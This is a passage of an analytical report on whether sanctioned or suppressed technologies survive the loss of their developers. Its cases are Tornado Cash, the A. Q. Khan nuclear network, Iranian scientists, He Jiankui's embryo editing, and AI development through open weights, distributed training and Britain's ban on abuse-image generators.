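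The researchers compare this to a bank run. Some users left because they feared the law, which reduced the privacy of those who remained and gave them a reason to leave too. BNB Smart Chain and Polygon lost nearly as much activity as Ethereum despite weaker ties to the United States. The researchers think this was partly because the same wallet companies served all three and applied the same restrictions everywhere.

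Three of the largest relayers handled their last transaction within days of the sanctions announcement, and seven of the ten largest never returned, according to Bitquery, which sells blockchain data. This supports the IAPS idea of deterring a network's suppliers. But Dutch police arrested Pertsev, a Tornado Cash developer, in the same week, so nobody can separate the effect of the sanctions from the effect of his arrest.

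Other measurements give different pictures, mainly because they count different things. For example, Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports the amount of money received, not the number of transactions:

| Source | What it measured | After the sanctions of August 2022 | After the delisting of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains | Down more than 90% within a month | No clear recovery by June 2025 |
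| Blockworks | Money received | Down 68% in 30 days | Not covered |
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions on Ethereum | Down 97% | No separate figure |
| Bitquery | Deposits on Ethereum | Down about 90% within two months | Record month in July 2026, but a third fewer depositors |
| TRM Labs | Share of all crypto mixing | From about half to 16% | More than 40% in late 2025, just over 20% in 2026 |

The figure of 90 per cent is too high for the whole period of the sanctions. Bitquery counted about 150,000 deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency, in the 32 months before the sanctions and about 43,000 in the 31 months they lasted, a drop of 71 per cent. The counts by Cristodaro and colleagues imply nearly the same totals. They also say that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. That must be a mistake, because it would come to over 500,000 deposits, and they found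 only about 202,000 up to June 2025. They probably meant a peak.

The sources also disagree about the recovery. Cristodaro and colleagues say in their summary that activity partly recovered after the delisting, but they report no rebound in the body of the paper. Bitquery found that deposits rose by 69 per cent in April 2025, the first full month after the delisting, and that the number of depositing addresses more than doubled. The increase started from such a low level that it would be easy to miss on a chart that also shows the 2022 peak. Cristodaro and colleagues' study of three blockchains also ended less than three months after the delisting, while Bitquery followed Ethereum until August 2026.

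By then Tornado Cash had more deposits than ever, but most were small, and the largest depositors supplied a greater share of the money than before the sanctions. In the record month of July 2026, 65 per cent of deposits were of the smallest permitted size and made up 0.6 per cent of the money. The hundred largest depositors supplied 42 per cent of all the ether deposited after the delisting, compared with 24 per cent before the sanctions. On one day in November 2025, sixteen new addresses that seem to have acted together deposited about 107,000 ether, a third of the total for that three-month period. One person can own many addresses, so the number of people may have fallen by more than a third.

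The users who left were mostly the lawful ones. Wu and Bear found that before the sanctions about 14 per cent of depositors had received their money from a cryptocurrency exchange, which normally checks its customers' identities. During the sanctions the share fell below 3 per cent. They also cite a study that found attackers used Tornado Cash in 78 per cent of security incidents on Ethereum up to mid-2025. The sanctions therefore reduced total use of the program much more than the use the government most wanted to stop. However, criminals' money became easier to trace because fewer people were using the program.

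### Whether the tool, its use and its development survived

A tool survives as long as someone keeps a working copy. Its use survives if people still rely on it, and its development survives if someone keeps repairing and improving it. PGP, the Liberator and Tornado Cash all survived as tools, which was the easiest of the three because it took almost no effort once copies were public.

Tornado Cash lost most of its users, even though its contracts never stopped working, because the wallet companies, relayers and ordinary depositors it relied on were afraid of the law. Mixers are unusually vulnerable to this because they protect each user less when others leave. A printed gun works just as well if fewer people own one, so a similar campaign against gun files would probably achieve less.

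Development depended on a few skilled people in all three cases, including cryptography, where the legal victory was clearest. In 1998 a published standard called OpenPGP allowed anyone to write software compatible with PGP. A German programmer, Werner Koch, wrote the most widely used free version, GnuPG. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Koch had maintained GnuPG almost alone since 1997 and was running out of money. Readers and technology companies quickly donated enough for him to continue. GnuPG had come to rely on one man even though the work was legal, nobody had tried to remove him, and thousands of people could copy the software.

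Nobody can repair Tornado Cash's main contracts, since the developers gave up the power to change them. Work could continue only on the parts around them, and attackers compromised two of these. In May 2023 an attacker used a misleading proposal to take over the voting system through which members ran the project, and held it for several days. In early 2024 users learned that someone had altered a version of the website so that it could steal their secret codes. The original team might have missed both attacks too, but a project is easier to hijack when fewer experienced people check its code.

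Most of the later progress on mixers came from other projects. Railgun launched in 2021 and in 2023 began checking deposits against lists of stolen and sanctioned money. Its share of transactions among Ethereum's privacy tools rose from 13 per cent in 2022 to about 70 per cent in 2025, according to Wu and Bear. Privacy Pools, launched in March 2025, lets users prove when they withdraw money that it came from deposits that had passed a check. Both projects rely on outside companies to decide which money is suspect, which makes them more centralised than Tornado Cash in that respect.

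The sanctions thus did not stop people from developing mixers, but they rewarded developers who accepted some of what the government wanted. This was a much better result for the Treasury than Tornado Cash's survival suggests. It required that developers have a lawful alternative to work on, but not that every capable developer be removed. The designers of printed guns had no comparable way to satisfy the State Department, because a design that nobody could use to make a gun would have defeated their purpose.

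## Nuclear weapons and embryo editing: technologies that need laboratories

A stolen drawing of a uranium centrifuge is of little use without a factory, special materials and people who have built such a machine before, whereas anyone with a 3D printer can use a published gun file. Similarly, a scientist who wants to produce a gene-edited baby needs a fertility clinic and willing parents. A government trying to stop such work can therefore act against suppliers, plants and clinics as well as people. But a government that wants the work to continue can provide all of these itself, whoever leads the project.

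### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, if enriched further, a bomb. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) describes how Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 supplier companies. The following year the prime minister put him in charge of Pakistan's enrichment work. In 1983 a Dutch court tried him in his absence and convicted him of espionage, but he won an appeal two years later because he had never received a proper summons. American intelligence officials, who wanted to keep watching him, had twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him.

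At first Khan only bought equipment for Pakistan. In the mid-1980s he began to sell it too, through many of the same suppliers. Khan provided the designs and some surplus parts. His chief broker, the Sri Lankan businessman Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, placed orders and arranged shipping through companies in Dubai. Workshops in several countries made the components, sometimes apparently without knowing what they were for. One Malaysian firm, which signed a $13 million contract with Tahir in December 2001, later said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The main customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya alone reportedly paid more than $100 million. Iraq seems to have turned down an offer in 1990 because it suspected a trap.

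Researchers disagree about how much the network depended on its centre. *Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) describes nuclear supply networks of this period as star-shaped and recommends targeting the hubs, meaning countries such as Pakistan. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) describes a loose set of suppliers and middlemen, some of whom started deals without Khan. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the suppliers had other business and could manage without Khan, but no one else could provide nearly everything his customers needed.

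Pakistan tested this dependence in March 2001, when it forced Khan to retire from his laboratory. President Pervez Musharraf later admitted that suspicions about Khan's nuclear sales were a critical factor. Tahir signed the Malaysian contract nine months after Khan's retirement, and the network kept supplying Libya until late 2003. Khan was able to continue his business after losing his post because he remained free and his suppliers were abroad.

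### How the network ended

American and British intelligence agencies had infiltrated the network by then. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, they let it run until it seemed dangerous, and tracked one shipment from the factory. In October 2003 the authorities stopped the ship, the BBC China, on its way to Libya with parts for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme that December and handed over documents that showed where its components had come from, according to CFR's *NONPROLIFERATION*.

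Khan confessed on Pakistani television on February 4, 2004. Musharraf pardoned him and kept him under house arrest. Pakistan lifted restrictions on him in 2009 but still refused to let American or international inspectors question him, the Arms Control Association reported. He died in 2021.

Khan's removal alone cannot explain the collapse. Within a few months the network also lost its largest customer, its main workshop and its chief broker, whom Malaysia detained in 2004.

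Prosecutors achieved much less than the intelligence agencies. Germany tried Gotthard Lerch, an engineer accused of supplying Libya's project, but Malaysia would not let Tahir travel there to testify, and American and British intelligence were reluctant to share information. According to TIME, the court convicted Lerch of minor charges in 2008 and released him because of the time he had already spent in custody. A South African court gave Gerhard Wisser an 18-year sentence but suspended it, the Arms Control Association reports. In *Urs Walks*, Lewis (2008) found it shocking that none of the alleged middlemen, with the possible exception of Lerch, had spent a day in prison after a conviction.

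The Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his two sons also avoided further time in prison. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Swiss government destroyed nearly 900,000 files from their case in 2007, some of which revealed the family's work for the CIA. DW reports that the United States had lobbied Switzerland not to charge them. A court convicted all three in 2012, gave the father a suspended sentence and let the sons go because they had already served their terms while awaiting trial. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, notes that the judges doubted whether the family's guilt was minor enough to justify the agreed penalties.

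The United States sanctioned Khan, twelve associates and three companies in January 2009, almost five years after his confession. The US State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) describes the network as no longer operating, so the sanctions cannot have closed it. The department hoped they would prevent a revival and warn others. It ended its sanctions on Tahir in December 2019, according to Visual Compliance (2019).

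### Procurement without Khan

Only a few of about 40 people publicly linked to Khan were in prison in 2007, according to Fitzpatrick. Investigators were confident that none of the 40 was still in the business, but less sure about associates they had not identified. The remaining sellers were mostly individuals offering particular goods with both civilian and military uses. The black market had become more decentralised and less capable, because a customer could no longer order a nearly complete enrichment programme from one supplier.

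Governments continued to buy nuclear technology through covert networks. TIME's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* quotes Fitzpatrick's view that Iran had built its own network, at least as large as Khan's. More than a decade after Khan's confession, Pakistan was still buying through middlemen and front companies, mainly from China, according to researchers at King's College London. These buyers had state funding and direction, so their success doesn't show that Khan's associates had learned to operate without him.

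The network may not even have helped its customers. The State Department believed that it let them skip the slow stages of a weapons programme, but Montgomery argues that it slowed them down. They received incomplete plans and used or broken parts, without the tacit knowledge needed to make them work, and the distinctive parts alerted foreign intelligence agencies. Khan said Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure and trained people. Libya fits Montgomery's argument well, because it got almost nothing for its money. Iran fits less well, because it struggled for years with Khan's design but eventually ran thousands of centrifuges based on it.

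### The UN listings of Iranian scientists

In December 2006 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737* (2006) required all countries to freeze the assets of named people and organisations in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The council wanted to persuade Iran to comply with its demands and to constrain the development of sensitive technology. Dawood Agha-Jani, who ran a pilot enrichment plant according to the council's list, was among the first people named. In March 2007 the council added Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, a senior scientist at the defence ministry.

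The first resolution asked governments only to be vigilant about listed people's travel and to report it. In 2008, another resolution barred some of those people from entering or passing through other countries, as the Hong Kong Legislative Council explains.

These measures could stop a scientist from using a foreign bank account or attending a conference abroad, but not from working in Iran. In 2011 Iran's president promoted Abbasi to head of the Atomic Energy Organization, which runs the enrichment plants. Iran had installed a few hundred centrifuges by the end of 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013. It might have installed more if its specialists had been able to travel and buy freely, but the listings did not stop the programme. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, after much broader sanctions had cut its oil sales and its access to foreign banks.

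The UN dropped some of the names in January 2016 under that agreement, and its measures against the rest lapsed in October 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (CFSP) 2025/1971* (2025) records that the EU kept its own restrictions on certain people after that date. The Security Council had also agreed on a procedure called snapback, available until October 18, 2025, to restore its old sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

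Britain, France and Germany started this process on August 28, 2025, citing Iran's breaches of the agreement (UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025)). A month later the old resolutions applied again, and the United Nations restored a list of 43 people and 78 organisations. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, but Pakistan ordered asset freezes and travel bans against the people on the list (Government of Pakistan's *SRO 1892(I)/2025* (2025)).

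The UN restored the list as it stood before the 2015 agreement, so it included scientists who had died. The Council of the European Union (2025) also prepared to relist Abbasi, whom Israel had killed three months earlier.

### The killings of Iranian scientists

Killing a scientist is not a sanction, since it involves no listing or trial and nobody can reverse it. Between 2010 and 2012 attackers killed four Iranian scientists, and Abbasi survived a bomb attached to his car. In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence considered the architect of Iran's nuclear weapons programme, according to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*. Iran blamed Israel for these attacks. The defence ministry organisation that Fakhrizadeh had led continued within the state hierarchy under a new head.

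In June 2025 Israel killed scientists openly and in much larger numbers. Nine died in the first wave of attacks on June 13, according to UNB. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025) puts the total for the war at almost 20, including 11 whom the Israeli military named. Many of their relatives died too. One scientist, Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, survived a strike that killed his 17-year-old son, but another strike killed him about ten days later, Dawn reports.

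Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, claimed that losing the whole group had set the programme back "by quite a number of years". The institute described one of the victims as among the few Iranians with his expertise. Other analysts quoted by UNB expected capable scientists to take over after a delay, because the blueprints still existed and the next generation of doctoral students would work out the rest. An analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, wrote in *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (The Times, 2025) that neither bombing nor assassination could destroy the knowledge in a decades-old programme.

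These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because knowledge can survive in a country even if assembling another experienced team takes years. They differ mainly on how long that takes, and none of the outside analysts could inspect the programme. Zarka also had an obvious reason to give a high estimate.

Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear plants that June. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, reports that early intelligence assessments and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested the damage had delayed the programme by perhaps only months, although President Trump claimed to have obliterated it.

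The delays from bombing and from killings can overlap, so adding them together can overstate the total. In an invented example, Iran needs two years to rebuild its plants and three years to train replacements for the people killed, and does both at the same time. The programme resumes after three years, so the killings add one year to the delay from bombing. If training takes only one year, the killings add no delay.

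Any estimate also depends on what Iran would otherwise have done. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although it had enriched uranium far beyond the needs of its power plants. If Iran's leaders had not decided to build a weapon, the killings delayed only their ability to do so. The killings may also have made them more likely to decide to build one. Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) predicted that many in Tehran would call for a redoubled effort.

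During the war, Israel also threatened a much larger group of scientists through social media, apparently to hinder the recruitment of successors, according to the institute's analysis quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'*. A frightened physicist may move to civilian research or go abroad. Emigration creates a new danger, and WHMI's *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market* (2026) reported fears in April that Iranian expertise could be sold.

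### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Western governments had the same fear about Soviet weapons scientists after 1991, and chose to pay them. The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities agreed in 1992 to found the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, according to the National Academies. Weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the centre paid those whose projects it accepted. A sister centre did the same in Ukraine. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reports that Russian researchers were earning only about $100 a month in the mid-1990s. Even a modest grant could therefore make it easier to refuse an offer from abroad.

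The council concluded that the Moscow centre had improved international security. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, credit it with keeping thousands of weapons scientists in their own countries, doing peaceful work. But we cannot tell from the number who stayed how many would have left without a grant, since most people would not move to North Korea even if they were poorly paid.

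For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber surveyed Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were significantly less willing. The survey covered more than 600 people at twenty institutes, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. However, the atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, where many of the nuclear weapons specialists worked. The State Department programme that the survey was evaluating also paid for it. The grants may not explain the difference in willingness, because the scientists who won them may already have been more attached to Russia or to the West.

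The danger was real, at least elsewhere. According to TIME, Wisser and his associate Daniel Geiges, who set up a factory for Khan's network, were veterans of South Africa's abandoned nuclear weapons programme.

The science centres gave weapons scientists less reason to sell their expertise and did not restrict their travel. They were a partial measure, because a scientist could spend half the week on a civilian project and the other half on weapons. They also needed the host government's consent, and after Russia withdrew in 2015, the Moscow centre moved to Kazakhstan. A similar scheme for Iranian scientists would require Iran to let foreigners pay its weapons experts, which is hard to imagine while those experts are being hunted.

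### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had altered the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls could pass the changes on to their own children. Science News reported that scientists who saw his presentation doubted that the editing had worked properly or left other genes undamaged. A third edited baby was born to another couple the following year.

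In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and gave two colleagues shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The health authorities banned him for life from work in assisted reproduction, and the science ministry barred him from public research money. China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo only after his conviction, with a penalty of up to seven years (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024).

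He Jiankui left prison in 2022. By 2023 he was working from a mostly empty shared office outside Beijing, according to Michigan Public's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Hong Kong gave him a visa and revoked it within hours, alleging false statements. He told interviewers that private donors in China and America were paying for his research, and that he had turned down offers to resume his earlier work in countries with lax rules.

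It is unclear how much research he now does. Avaz's *Kineski "doktor Frankenštajn" vjeruje da su ljudi sada spremni* reports that in January 2026 he said he was experimenting on mice at a laboratory in Beijing and had been offered a post at a state-funded medical academy. It also describes a flat and bodyguard provided by an unnamed sponsor. But an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society reports that he admitted having no laboratory in Beijing. According to WIRED's *BABY MAKER*, he has yet to publish any results from his work on muscular dystrophy. The authorities have taken his passport, which amounts to an exit ban.

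The field lost very little scarce knowledge when He Jiankui was removed. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely estimated in the Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that hundreds or thousands of scientists could have done the experiment. Chinese, American and British researchers had already edited embryos in the laboratory. Yet in July 2026 He Jiankui was still the only researcher known to have edited embryos for implantation (McCarthy, *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, 2026).

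The best explanation for this long pause is that almost nobody could repeat the work legally. A scientist would also need doctors, embryologists and parents, any of whom could refuse or inform the authorities. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for couples at risk of having deaf children, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. He Jiankui's imprisonment probably frightened other scientists too, but it came alongside stricter laws and widespread condemnation, so its separate effect is unknown. There could also be secret cases.

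His punishment did not make Chinese gene research safe in general. McCarthy describes a young girl who died in a 2025 gene-editing trial, not involving embryos, at a leading Shanghai hospital. The hospital's own ethics board linked the treatment to her death, but the penalties were minor and the doctors did not disclose the outcome. A scientist at a prestigious hospital might conclude that China punishes a public scandal more severely than a concealed failure.

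### The new embryo-editing companies

Interest in edited babies returned in 2025 as better editing tools became available, according to WYSU's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025). That October, the American company Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. It promised not to attempt a pregnancy unless the research supported doing so.

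Another entrant, the Canadian entrepreneur Cathy Tie, was once married to He Jiankui. She co-founded Manhattan Genomics in August 2025, but it closed four months later after the founders fell out, according to Dir.bg, a Bulgarian news site that cites the *Guardian*. She has since begun planning Origin Genomics, a New York company that would legally edit embryos to prevent inherited diseases. She promises to work openly, but has released few details.

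Academic research also continues. In June 2026, scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, and others feared this would encourage attempts to produce gene-edited babies (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*).

These ventures entered the field after a pause and are not a movement that survived by decentralising. He Jiankui's project ended when he lost his laboratory, and no deputies took it over. The companies have their own founders, investors and staff, and their only obvious link to him is his former marriage to Tie. Several groups can now decide independently what to research, but that was already true of embryo research before 2018.

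The newcomers resemble the outsiders who entered medical subfields after an eminent scientist died, except that those outsiders could work legally. Since 2015, Congress has blocked American regulators from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A company can therefore raise money and improve its methods in the United States, but it cannot lawfully produce a baby there.

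## Whether AI research could continue without its leaders

Anyone can copy a finished AI model's weights, but training a better model takes a large data centre and people who have run one before. Losing the field's leaders would therefore affect the development of new models much more than the use of existing ones.

### What a government could take away

An AI developer needs people, compute, data, code and trained weights. They differ in how easily someone can copy them, spread them over many places or take them away:

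| Ingredient | Copying | Dispersal | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Impossible, though they can teach others over several years | Easy, unless a state restricts their travel, as China reportedly does with some AI specialists | A state can arrest, deport or confine those within its reach |
| Compute | Impossible without an advanced chip factory | Possible, but slow connections between sites hold up training | Customs officers can seize chips, and a data centre can cut off a customer |
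| Data | Easy for public text, harder for private records | Easy | Difficult once others have copies |
| Code | Easy once someone publishes or leaks it | Easy | Practical only while it is secret |
| Trained weights | Easy, because they are files | Easy | Practical only before publication |

People and compute are the two inputs to AI research that nobody can copy, and neither is much use without the other. A foreign government can usually restrict access to the chips more easily than it can act against the engineers, because the chips come from a few factories and the engineers may never leave their own country. The developer's own government can act against both. But if it arrests a laboratory's director, the company keeps everything else unless the state closes it too.

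### Published weights after their authors have gone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, downloaded copies will keep working even if the developer deletes the original page, goes bankrupt or goes to prison. Users with suitable hardware can run the model without help from the people who made it. They can also adapt it by training it further on their own examples, which usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute.

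A government can still discourage people from using the copies. The American order of October 2026 against DeepSeek also requires federal suppliers to keep the company's products out of their own systems. Steptoe expects this to deter technology companies that want government work from using DeepSeek's open models for any purpose. A contractor may therefore replace software built on DeepSeek's code even though it still works.

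The Department of Homeland Security justified the order mainly by the risk that prompts and personal data would reach servers in China, where the government could demand them. That risk applies to people who use DeepSeek's own app, but not in the same way to an American firm that runs the weights on its own machines, though the weights could contain hidden flaws, which is a different danger. The order treats the app and locally run weights alike. It does not apply to other Chinese developers, so for now a contractor could switch to one of their open models. As with Tornado Cash, copies of the software remain available, and lawful users are the first to stop using them.

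Weights also go out of date, and anyone training the next model usually has to supply the training data and unpublished know-how again.

By most measurements, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that open models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch AI had previously found a gap of three months, or 7 points, so the gap seems to have widened slightly.

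Other measurements differ from this average. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. According to Steptoe, American officials allege that some Chinese developers are only weeks behind in hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people behind the WeirdML test, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that is right, the four-month average should be seven or eight months. Some of the difference may arise because outside companies host open models badly, which lowers the models' scores on private tests.

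For many users, a lag of a few months hardly matters. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and office tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

These figures show how fast Moonshot, Z.ai and other companies with salaried engineers and large data centres follow the frontier. They don't show that AI could advance without its leading companies. If Moonshot, Z.ai and the others lost their staff or chips, their published models would remain, but the gap with the frontier would grow every time a closed laboratory released a better one.

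Matching a leading model also takes much less compute than building it first. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six and a half months later, scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Epoch AI calls the Grok 4 figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference. Moonshot could use methods that others had worked out in the meantime. It may also have trained on the answers of stronger models, as American officials allege. A follower that depends on either would slow down if the leaders stopped, even if it faced no restrictions itself.

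### Training a model over the internet

People who want to develop AI without large companies often hope to use distributed training. Ordinary training takes place in one data centre, where thousands of chips work on the same model and compare results every few seconds over very fast cables. The internet cannot carry so much data so often, so in distributed training each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a while on a share of the data. It then sends the other sites a compressed summary of how its copy has changed. Software merges these summaries into a common version, which every site uses to start the next round.

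Training one model across several sites has limits. If the sites work alone for too long, their copies of the model drift apart and merge badly, but if they exchange updates too often, they spend most of their time waiting. With larger models, the sites must send more data and each needs more memory. A project that accepts strangers must also check their work, since a faulty or malicious update could damage the shared model.

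The largest publicly known completed run of this kind is Covenant-72B, announced by a group called Covenant AI in March 2026. *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark, reports that about 20 participants trained it, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. *Covenant-72B* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, reports that each round took about 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. INTELLECT-1, an earlier distributed model a seventh of the size, needed more than eight minutes of communication per round. Slow connections are therefore a smaller obstacle than they were.

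The number of chips is a bigger one. The table compares Covenant-72B with three models that companies trained:

| Model | Trained by | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | About 20 participants over the internet | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about 1,050 times as much |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 86 times as much |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 times as much |
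| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | – |

The figure for Covenant-72B assumes six operations per parameter for each word fragment of training data, which is a common rule of thumb. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion word fragments. The other three figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Newer closed models may well have used more compute than Grok 4, which would make the gap even wider.

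*Import AI 439* (Clark, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest active network, the one behind Covenant-72B, was performing 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> useful operations a second. Training Grok 4 at that rate would have taken nearly 18 years. Matching Grok 4's training compute in the time Covenant-72B took would require about 21,000 participants with eight B200 chips each, even if coordinating them did not slow the training.

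Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, close to Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. So the best distributed model was more than two and a half years behind on this test, compared with a few months for the best open models from companies.

The comparison with Grok 4 may still overstate how far distributed projects are from training a strong model. Kimi K2.5 is far better than Covenant-72B and took only about twelve times as much compute. A distributed project could plausibly grow twelvefold, but it would also need data and engineers as good as Moonshot's.

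### Who makes the decisions

Most leading open models come from conventionally managed companies. Alibaba, for example, decides when to train the next Qwen model, what data to use and whether to publish the weights. Outsiders can adapt published weights without asking, which decentralises leadership over adaptations but leaves the company in charge of new models.

Distributed training spreads computers across several sites, but the same people can remain in charge. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a training run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's, drawing ten gigawatts of electricity. A single company could own every site used for such a run, having spread them out only because no one place could supply enough power.

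A project can also spread its decisions among many people while depending on a single computer. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers from many countries took part in BigScience, which trained an open language model called BLOOM. They divided the decisions among working groups, and the company Hugging Face coordinated the project. But they trained BLOOM on one French public supercomputer near Paris, so the French government could have ended the run by withdrawing access.

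Most earlier distributed projects admitted only approved contributors, but people could join Covenant-72B without approval and earn digital currency on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. Covenant AI had designed the model and the rules for joining, however. Participants could not choose what to train, so they were more like suppliers than leaders.

A month later Covenant AI left Bittensor. It accused one of the network's founders, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the part of the network where it worked, and called the arrangement "decentralization theatre", according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). This is only one side's account, but if it is accurate, power in the network was centralised even though its computers were dispersed. Bittensor's currency fell by more than 20 per cent after the announcement, which would have reduced what participants earned for their chips.

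The departure was an unplanned test of whether the network could manage without its most successful team. Twelve days later, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a much larger model on the same part of the network. These plans are evidence that the remaining members wanted to continue, but not yet that they could.

### Britain's ban on abuse-image generators

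Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans a capability itself, regardless of who has it or where it came from. Under the Act, it is a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which means anything made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. The definition includes programs, services and information in electronic form, so it covers model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

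The government explains its reasons for the offence in a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Computer-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal, but the models specially adapted to generate them were not. Offenders had been training ordinary models on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, and selling the results. The offence does not target the developers of the ordinary models. Ministers can permit suitable organisations to possess such a generator for testing, so that safety research can continue.

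Because possession is a crime, police do not need to erase every copy of a model's weights. Each copy is evidence against the person who keeps it. The law also covers loosely organised groups. If an association without legal status commits the offence, anyone who helps manage it and consented to the crime is also guilty. The law still applies to British citizens who move abroad, although police would find it harder to investigate them there. It mostly cannot reach foreigners who supply such models from other countries.

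The offence has no enforcement record yet. The act became law on April 29, 2026, but only some parts took effect on June 29, and the rest will follow in stages (DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026)). In August the official text still marked the sections on abuse-image generators as "prospective", with no start date. No prosecution under them seems to have become public by mid-November. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, is guidance for police on a separate offence, which covers tools for making fake nude images.

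Police can already prosecute people for the images. UKNIP's *Strood Man First in Kent Convicted for Creating AI Deepfake Sex Images* describes a man who pleaded guilty in June 2026 to creating intimate AI images without consent and to possessing indecent images of a child. He was under court supervision after an earlier conviction, and monitoring software on his phone alerted officers. He had uploaded photographs from social media to AI platforms. Someone who does this does not need to possess an adapted model, so the new offence may matter more for suppliers of such services than for their customers.

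AI-generated child abuse imagery was increasing before the ban could have had any effect. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery and has it removed, found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). The article also reports that the communications regulator, Ofcom, has proposed that online platforms do more to tackle such material, with fines of up to 10 per cent of global revenue.

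Once the ban takes effect, these counts will be an imperfect measure of its impact, because they also depend on how hard the charity looks. Tracking how openly offenders offer adapted models would be more informative. The charity once found an anonymous web page with links to models imitating 128 named victims. If pages like that disappeared, new offenders would find it harder to start, even if existing ones kept their copies.

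Adapting a model can take little compute, so this ban has to work mainly by deterring people and removing suppliers. It helps that almost everyone condemns the conduct and that honest researchers lose very little by obeying.

### Proposed bans on superintelligence research

A ban on superintelligence would face nearly the opposite conditions. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. Researchers working towards it are respected and well paid, and they currently need enormous amounts of computing power.

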